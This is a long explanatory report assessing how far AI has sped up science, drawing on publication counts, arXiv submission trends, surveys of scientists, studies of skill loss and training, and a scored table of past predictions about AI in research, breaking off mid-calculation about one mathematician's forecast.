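The number of papers in OpenAI's October release, 722, is a poor guide to how far mathematics advanced. Researchers who study whether AI has sped up whole fields have the same problem. Scientific progress can't be measured directly, so they count things that usually come with it, and each count has flaws. The number of papers depends partly on how easy they are to write. Citations measure attention, which often goes to fashionable topics. Patent counts include patents filed to block competitors and miss inventions that companies keep secret. Counting solved problems comes closer to measuring progress, but it leaves out work that raises a new question instead of answering an old one.

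### Research productivity before AI

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided counting papers. They looked at what research achieves, such as denser computer chips, and divided it by the effort that went in:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 41% growth a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to growth therefore fell by more than 6% a year over about 45 years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in many other industries.

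At the rate of decline for chips, a tool that doubled every researcher's productivity would offset about 11 years of decline. A field whose progress stays steady after scientists adopt AI may still have benefited, if it would otherwise have slowed down or needed more people.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

In the largest study of scientists who use AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained BERT, a language model, to identify research that used AI from each paper's title and abstract. Against a sample that experts had labeled by hand, BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed papers. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of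 the total. Many of these used older methods, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, so the results mostly describe AI before chatbots.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner.

These gaps would exaggerate AI's effect if stronger scientists, or those in richer laboratories, were more likely to adopt it. The definition of an AI user also creates a statistical bias. Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published a paper that used AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to qualify. Suppose half of all scientists write 30 papers and half write five, each paper has a 1% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on output. About 26% of the first group and 5% of the second would count as AI users. The users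 would average 26 papers and the others 16, a difference of 63%.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and the AI users still did better. But scientists who start out alike may diverge later for reasons other than AI, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully establish causation. The size of the gap also differs between versions of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators, quoted an earlier version in which AI users published only 67% more papers but became team leaders four years sooner.

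### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI were more alike in topic than other papers. They used another model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how much of the space a batch of papers spanned. Batches of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers worked on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. Researchers used AI mainly on topics with plenty of data, and a topic's existing funding or attention made little difference.

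This is evidence that AI papers cluster, but not that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. AI papers are less than 1% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the overall range of topics would not shrink. It would shrink only if scientists abandoned other questions to work on data-rich ones, and comparing two sets of papers can't show whether they did.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, especially when scientists adapt AI to their own field instead of importing a tool. Both results could be true, since papers can each be unusual for their field and still resemble one another. Both studies use publication records, which contain little information about how the scientists chose their questions.

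### Language models and the number of papers

Chatbots helped researchers with writing, which every field requires. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. It counted authors as adopters from the first month in which one of their abstracts looked like the work of a language model. After adopting, they posted more papers than similar authors who had not adopted: 36.2% more on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and related fields, 52.9% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% more on the social science server SSRN. The increases were largest for authors with Asian names, which fits the idea that the models help most with writing in a second language.

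The way the study dates adoption may account for some of the increase. A detector is more likely to flag one of an author's abstracts in a month when the author posts several papers, so apparent adoption often coincides with a productive period. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes simulations and placebo tests that produced similar increases even when language models had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues themselves warn that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity.

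Other researchers tried to reduce the bias by matching each adopter with a non-adopter who had almost the same publication record, field and career stage in 2021. They report in ProMarket (2026), an online magazine from the University of Chicago, that adopters published about 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. But they identified adopters by words such as "delve" and "meticulous", and people who write more have more chances to use those words.

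Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, avoided the problem by counting every paper submitted to arXiv instead of tracking individual authors (Contaldi, 2026). From 2022 to 2025, submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year, roughly the usual rate. Chatbots could still have raised the output of the people who used them. If a fifth of authors adopted them and each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by only about 7% over several years, and arXiv's annual growth often varies by that much.

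The increase became obvious after companies released models in late 2025 that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their previous trend. The rise was largest in fields where research consists mainly of reasoning and writing. The figures below compare January to September of each year with the same months of the year before and exclude papers also listed under computer science.

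| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Astrophysics | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 19.7% | −3.4% |

The two branches of high-energy physics are useful to compare because their researchers share conferences and funders. Output growth accelerated sharply among theorists but not among experimenters, who still have to wait for their instruments. Amdahl's law would predict this, though the pattern is less clear when each branch is compared with its longer trend, because the experimental series is small and noisy. Differences in AI adoption don't explain the pattern, since mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding tool in the one survey Contaldi cites,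 yet mathematics had the largest rise.

Mathematics submissions to arXiv rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors, and few of the extra papers came from a handful of prolific ones. The increase does not necessarily mean that more mathematics was done. From October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

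### The materials study that MIT disowned

None of these studies was an experiment, but *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to report one. Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, claimed that a large US company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, starting at randomly chosen times. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more new products. Toner-Rodgers also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted effort testing bad suggestions.

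These results closely fit the economic theory of bottlenecks. The gain shrank at each step from discovery to product, and human judgment became more valuable once ideas were easy to produce. The *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered the paper, and the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

On May 16, 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025)) and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Privacy law kept MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review. Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The paper's numbers are therefore not evidence for or against AI, and their agreement with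 theory doesn't support the theory.

### Patents and code at companies

Some less direct evidence on companies remains. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) followed 2,600 publicly listed US companies from 2011 to 2021 and used records of software installations to date when 518 of them adopted AI. Three years after adoption, these companies' patent filings had risen about 19% relative to those of companies that had not adopted AI, and their new patents were also cited more. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already improving faster.

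The adopters also spent more on research and hired more inventors, so not all of the 19% increase is higher research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense. For example, a company that filed 19% more patents with 10% more inventors would produce only about 8% more patents per inventor. Acharya and colleagues find that patents per inventor rose. But the software in their data includes general machine-learning tools that a company might use for sales forecasts as well as research, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

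More recent evidence from AI companies is mostly about code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Easier coding also encourages people to write programs they would once have considered not worth the effort. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa estimates that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That is a strong assumption, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

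### Discoveries in software, mathematics and optimization

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR took another approach and gathered public records of discoveries to see whether any had sped up. The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit:

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times |
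| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's showed any sign of AI involvement. Many of the extra flaws may also matter little. Across all software, newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. The second figure may still rise, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months or years after its discovery.

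Mathematics has probably accelerated too. From 2019 to 2025, people solved just under two problems a year from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. In the roughly eight months after Green last revised the list, in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems resolved two more problems and half of another.

METR found no clear change in optimization, where researchers try to make a program faster or better at a fixed task. In one contest, entrants train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on the same hardware. They have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for only a small share of that reduction. In a similar contest with an image-recognition model, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a gain that was not unusually large by past standards.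 The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual pace with almost no credited help from AI.

METR suggests four possible reasons for the difference between fields:

- People may have spent far more money on using AI to search for vulnerabilities.
- Some kinds of discovery may be harder for language models.
- AI companies may keep improvements to their own training methods secret.
- Some records may be too poor to reveal an acceleration.

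Easy checking can't explain the difference by itself, since a speed record is about as easy to verify as a software flaw. The way people count discoveries may explain part of it. Every new flaw adds to the total, whereas an optimization counts only if it beats the best result so far. If an AI system produced a hundred programs almost as fast as the record, they would not appear in these data.

One of METR's flat series stopped being flat within three months. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic steps, and mathematicians had lowered their best bound on the exponent ω by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. In November the company proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI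 Claims, and Not 2*. The earlier lack of progress therefore didn't show that the problem was beyond AI. Still, the exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, so a lower one doesn't necessarily make today's programs faster.

### Could more papers mean slower progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that producing papers faster may even hold science back. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

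In their account, the bottleneck is largely scientists' attention. Suppose the researchers in a field can read 100 papers a month, and ten of the 100 that appear are important. AI then doubles the number of papers to 200, of which 12 are important. If researchers pick 100 at random, they will find on average only six important papers, down from ten, even though more were published. In practice researchers don't choose at random, but they may rely on famous names and well-cited papers, which makes it harder for unfamiliar ideas to get noticed.

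The result depends on how well readers can tell good papers from bad ones. A perfect filter would find all 12. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI has weakened one existing filter. Papers written without AI help were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if their writing was more complex. Among AI-assisted papers the relationship reversed, so polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, also warns that the human effort needed to check AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

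Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons for concern besides the number of papers. Earlier reviews found errors in how more than 600 papers across 30 fields used machine learning. AI could also keep a wrong theory in use longer by making its predictions more accurate, much as astronomers kept the Earth-centered model by adding more and more small circles to the planets' orbits. But AI can also look for errors, and Narayanan and Kapoor would like developers to build more tools that do this.

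Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on whether science has slowed. One widely cited measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources. AlphaFold was not disruptive by that measure, as they point out. Citation habits have also changed over time. Their claim that AI will widen the gap between papers and progress depends partly on too many papers having caused the slowdown, which nobody has established. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses the language models of 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were making predictions about much more capable systems.

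Another reply is that benefits take time to appear. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that the productivity paradox is recurring, in which a new technology spreads long before it raises measured productivity. In an early example, factories gained little from their first electric motors. In Acharya and colleagues' data, the adopters' lead in patents became clear only two years after adoption. On that timetable, the effects of the models released in late 2025 would not become clear in patents until late 2027. But a long enough lag could explain away any disappointing result, so people who make this argument should say which measure they expect to improve and by when.

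In mathematics, a surge in papers has coincided with a surge in the major results djbinder counted. Those results were easy to notice because mathematicians already knew the problems. A new idea that doesn't address a known problem is harder to notice among the 8,203 papers submitted in September 2026.

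## How the work and skills of scientists have changed

It is hard to tell from publication records how scientists spend their working week, but surveys and usage logs show that many use AI every day and spend part of the time it saves checking its output. It is much less clear whether they are losing skills, because hardly anyone has tested this.

### A survey of 637 scientists

The most detailed survey is *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how they use AI. About 47% use it every day, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. Nearly three-quarters said it saves them time, on average 6.9 hours a week. That average covers only people who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's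 Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the others saved nothing, the average for the whole sample would be about five hours.

The scientists put most of this time back into research. They used nearly 30% of it to produce more, about a fifth for experiments and data collection, and another fifth for harder questions.

When asked what held their work back most, 24% of respondents named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. And 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than three years earlier, while about 25% had a smaller one.

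Amdahl's law would predict this if AI sped up mainly the early steps. But the backlog may also be growing because some laboratories keep weak ideas that they would once have thrown away. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

AI also seems to affect which projects scientists choose. More than 60% said it had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, yet nearly half said it pushed them toward safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky projects.

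### How far to trust the seven hours

A survey like this can establish how useful scientists find AI, but it is a poor way to measure the time saved, because respondents have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers, allowing them to use AI on about half of their tasks, chosen at random. The developers thought afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the size of the misjudgment is still a reason for caution about self-reported time savings.

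Time spent checking AI output also makes the saving harder to estimate. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of 6.9 hours is about 1.7 hours, and respondents who forgot to subtract it would have overstated their net saving. Researchers in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share on checking, probably because checking a prediction in those fields often means running an experiment.

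Hall notes that the sample may also include too many frequent AI users because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels. More than 80% of respondents said that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over three years. Contaldi's count of arXiv papers gives a much less favorable picture, with submissions outside computer science growing at roughly their usual rate until late 2025.

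Usage logs don't rely on scientists remembering how they used AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In Google's logs, by contrast, quantitative analysis and modeling made up about 42% of the research conversations. The two companies sort conversations differently and have different users, so neither figure describes scientists in general.

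The ChatGPT users asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required more expertise. Chat logs don't record checking done outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper or rerunning an analysis, so they can't confirm the survey's figures on checking.

Logs of AI use can also differ from what scientists say about themselves. Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, an article in a Dutch university magazine, describes a survey of 3,200 researchers, 58% of whom used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. They preferred to do the creative work themselves. But in ChatGPT logs, Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Scientists who sign up for a ChatGPT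 plan may be more willing than most to share creative work with AI.

### Who gained in structural biology

AlphaFold2's predictions were free for structural biologists to use. Yu (2026) studied how their careers changed, using a difference-in-differences comparison with life scientists in other fields. The structural biologists did not publish more papers overall, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their publications in high-impact journals by 4%. They also moved away from their original lines of research.

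These gains were uneven. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research, and the gap in citations between the two groups widened. A likely reason is that predictions are most useful to teams that already have the equipment to test them and know which proteins matter. Other scientists may also notice and cite a well-known laboratory's work more readily. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

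Some laboratories changed whom they hired. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic groups that competed in CASP, the contest that AlphaFold's first version won in 2018. Cavalli expected specialist laboratory heads to expand and hire computer scientists, and generalist heads to cut back. According to Hill and Stein's summary of the study's 2024 version, laboratories run by life science specialists did hire more computer scientists. These groups were trying to predict structures themselves, so the finding may not apply to laboratories that only use the predictions.

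Mohammed AlQuraishi, one of the structure prediction researchers whose work AlphaFold overtook, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that he arrived at the 2018 CASP meeting feeling melancholy, but that his mood lifted as he assessed the advance more calmly. Greener (2025) reports that structural biology is thriving, because AlphaFold works only some of the time and biologists still need experiments to interpret a structure. CASP itself has struggled to get funding.

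### Running the robots

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, people set the direction of research, decide what to test next and improve the machines. Some of this work is mundane; according to Scientific American, the team once had to make a fake finger so that the robots could start a piece of equipment. When racks jam at night, graduate students can use the laboratory's cameras to deal with the problem from bed.

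Such a laboratory needs few people, but those people need different skills. The Innovative Genomics Institute, also in Berkeley, has a $1 million automated setup for studying microbes from the guts of cattle. One microbiologist and one automation engineer run it.

Many experimental scientists have seen much less change. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly some of those in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. All of this evidence comes from interviews and visits, not from records of how staff spend their time.

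Automation can also make older expertise more valuable. Finding the A-Lab's mistakes required chemists who could read X-ray patterns and knew the literature on disordered crystals.

### Forecasters with two kinds of model

Weather forecasters were already used to comparing models that disagreed, so learned models changed their work less abruptly. They now have to know the weaknesses of both learned and physics-based models. For a tropical cyclone, for example, a forecaster might rely on ECMWF's AIFS for the storm's path but use other sources for its strength, which AIFS tends to underestimate.

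Hurricane Melissa is an example of this judgment. As the storm neared Jamaica in October 2025, Philippe Papin of the US National Hurricane Center wrote in a public forecast discussion that about 40 of the 50 forecasts in Google DeepMind's ensemble had it reaching category 5, the top of the scale. Papin did not yet predict this himself because the track was still uncertain, but he mentioned it as a possibility. Melissa hit Jamaica as a category 5 hurricane.

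After each season, the center scores its official forecasts against the individual models, a record few other professions have. One storm can't establish whether forecasters improve on the models, but the center can measure this over many storms.

### Mathematicians' changed careers

Noga Alon of Princeton has solved a few dozen Erdős problems but has now stopped trying to solve more. He told Quanta Magazine that there was no point once AI had started to solve them. Terence Tao has stepped back from the online community around the problems to concentrate on other work.

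People outside the profession have begun to produce results. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He studies the AI's argument until he understands it, then simplifies and generalizes it.

Liam Price, one of the two friends behind the solution to Erdős Problem 728, asks a chatbot for a proof, gives the proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the argument seems to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the result, so he and his friend Kevin Barreto find mathematicians who can. In May 2026 they published a solution to another Erdős problem with Tao and other experts as co-authors. This depends on experts who are willing to give their time, and many amateurs who post long AI-written proofs find no one to read them.

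Some leading mathematicians have moved to AI companies. On July 23, 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at what they currently do. Alon says that a number of first-rate mathematicians have left universities for AI companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is." This evidence is anecdotal, and how many have moved is unknown.

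Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a conference in Philadelphia last July. Many were optimistic about their own research, at least for the near future. The most common use of AI they described was finding techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would help, but AI now points him to the results he needs. These interviews took place before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so some of the optimists may have since changed their minds.

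### Evidence on lost skills

Finding out whether scientists are losing skills would require testing them without AI, and there is very little evidence of this kind from the sciences covered here. Structural biologists have had limited opportunity to lose skills so far, because their laboratories have kept measuring structures at the same rate and they have stayed in practice.

The best-known measurement of how skills change after AI is introduced comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland, who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. At the end of 2021 the centers introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months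 before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The endoscopists may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since randomized trials have generally found that such AI raises detection, the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

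If the decline in skill was real, it took only about three months and affected people with years of practice. The closest parallels in science are repetitive visual searches, such as spotting unusual cells under a microscope or reading X-ray patterns. The study provides little evidence about skills such as planning an experiment or choosing a research question.

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it anymore. Few scientists, for example, can still do long calculations by hand as fast as their predecessors. The dangerous losses are in skills people need to check AI, because a chemist who can no longer read X-ray patterns can't notice when the software misreads one.

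### Training newcomers

Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who mostly had it write the code. The experiment covered one short task, but learning unfamiliar software is a normal part of many scientists' training.

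In mathematics, supervisors usually give graduate students open but manageable problems so that they learn to do research. AI can now solve many of these problems. *Understanding AI* retells a story from the mathematician William Thurston, who early in his career proved one theorem after another about structures called foliations but was less successful at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area, and the subfield died. AI could do the same to many subfields at once, leaving students with less to work on and fewer experts to learn from.

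Laboratories may also have fewer places for beginners. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had on average about two junior authors (people who had not yet led a project), while other papers had almost three. The difference in established authors was much smaller, with about 3.6 on AI papers and 4.0 on others. Computational projects may always have needed fewer assistants, so this doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone. But scientists would evidently welcome such a replacement. In Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, Fengli Xu, who co-wrote the study, says that few people in his audiences raise a hand when he asks whether AlphaFold would help their research. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% say yes.

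The evidence on how young scientists fare after AI adoption is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that those who used AI began leading projects more than a year sooner. Yu found that lead authors on protein structure papers had more years of experience on average after AlphaFold2 than before. Young scientists who master AI could be advancing faster while fewer newcomers get to lead, but average experience would also rise if senior scientists were simply starting more projects.

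## How past predictions about AI in science turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Eight years later, a radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few acquaintances had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

### A rule for scoring

It is easy to reinterpret a prediction once the outcome is known, so the scores in the table follow a fixed rule:

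- A prediction with a deadline is right if the event happened in time, late if it happened afterward, and missed if the deadline passed and it still hasn't happened.
- A doubt is overtaken once a system has done what the doubter thought unlikely or far off.
- A prediction without a deadline gets no verdict, only a note of what has happened so far.
- A claim is about a task if it concerns one kind of work, such as proving a theorem. It is about a field if it concerns what a whole field, industry or profession achieves. A remark that makes both kinds of claim gets two rows.

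| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | About | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers, 1957–58 | A computer will discover and prove an important theorem | Ten years | Task | Late by about 30 to 60 years |
| *Fortune* magazine, 1981 | Designing drugs by computer is the next industrial revolution | None | Field | No verdict; early examples in the 1990s |
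| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Task | Missed in 2021; true only of some findings by 2025 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals need no more trainee radiologists | None | Field | No verdict; record number of US training posts in 2025 |
| Andrei Lupas, biologist, 2020 | AlphaFold2 will change research, medicine and everything else | None | Field | No verdict; research has changed, early drug work not visibly |
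| Martin Schultz and colleagues, 2021 | Replacing physics-based weather forecasting will take fundamental breakthroughs | None | Task | Partly overtaken by 2025 |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | AI has a 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2025 | Task | Overtaken in July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2024 | AI will fit 50–100 years of biology into 5–10 | 5–10 years after "powerful AI" | Field | Still running |
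| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | His company will have AI-designed drugs in trials | End of 2025 | Field | Missed; he moved the date to the end of 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster, 2025 | Language models have made no discovery | None | Task | Overtaken in 2026 |
| Bartosz Naskręcki, mathematician, August 2026 | AI will solve 99% of current mathematical questions | End of 2026 | Field | Still running, almost certain to miss |

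### Predictions that came late or missed

Simon gave the 1957 speech, which he had written with Newell, and a journal published it the next year. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes the speech's four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence, because they had helped write a program that found proofs of theorems. But Simon warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

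The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s but interested mainly specialists. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 meets a much higher standard of importance. The psychology prediction, the only one about a whole field, still hasn't come true.

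Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes this forecast about diagnosis from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on regulation, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job.

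Gans draws on an article by Deena Mousa to describe how the two had turned out by 2025. Most models looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Developers needed new approval whenever they retrained a model, and insurers were reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients. Diagnosis took up only about a third of radiologists' time, so under Amdahl's law, even instant and perfect diagnosis would let them do at most 1.5 times as much work.

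US hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* cites an American College of Radiology projection that the number of radiologists will keep growing through 2055.

In an October 1981 cover story about Merck, *Fortune* called designing drugs by computer the next industrial revolution. Merck's chemists later used the measured shape of an enzyme to design dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug that US regulators approved in the mid-1990s. But the number of new drugs per dollar of research kept falling until about 2010.

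Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said he hoped it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. The delay suggests that even someone with inside knowledge can underestimate the time between designing a molecule and giving it to the first patient. It is little evidence about the industry as a whole, because other companies already had dozens of AI-designed drugs in trials.

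Lupas, who helped assess AlphaFold2 at the protein structure contest CASP, said that it would change medicine, research and bioengineering. Hill and Stein also quote him as saying "it will change everything". Basic research has changed, but published early drug research had not visibly shifted by 2024. Lupas set no deadline for his predictions, and no result could test the claim that AlphaFold2 will change everything.

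### Doubts that AI overtook

*Can Deep Learning Beat Numerical Weather Prediction?* (Schultz et al., 2021) said that learned models might one day completely replace physics-based models and data assimilation, the step that estimates the current weather from observations, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. Four years later, ECMWF put into daily service a learned model that beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. That model still starts from an estimate made by data assimilation. The paper's doubt about using AI to compute the forecast is therefore out of date, but its doubt about replacing the whole system still holds.

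Patel was describing the present when he asked, in April 2025, why language models had memorized so much and yet "these models haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery" (quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*). There was arguably at least one exception, because in 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which combined a language model with an automatic checker, had found better solutions to a problem in combinatorics. But Patel was right that such cases were very rare.

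This changed within about a year. A language model helped solve an open Erdős problem nine months after Patel's remark, and another model disproved the unit-distance conjecture four months after that. The next major result came in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture (Fortune, 2026). The conjecture held that if a polynomial map passes a simple test, another polynomial map can undo it. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included it in a 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

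METR suggests that the models improved because developers, who had first trained them mostly on text written by people, increasingly trained them on problems where a computer can check the answer. This could explain why the discoveries came first in mathematics and software, although Patel had asked about discoveries in general.

Even close observers' assessments of AI models were soon out of date. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged models to be at about the level of a contest problem. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, that view was obsolete by May.

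### Naskręcki's million conjectures

Naskręcki made the boldest prediction in the table. In August 2026 he expected AI to prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month, at a growing rate, and at least a million by the end of the year. He also expected that by then AI would have solved 99% of the questions mathematicians had in August, and that people would understand few of the solutions.

The two numbers fit together only if growth is extremely fast. Starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly output would have to grow by a factor r such that

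$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + r^4 = 1000$$

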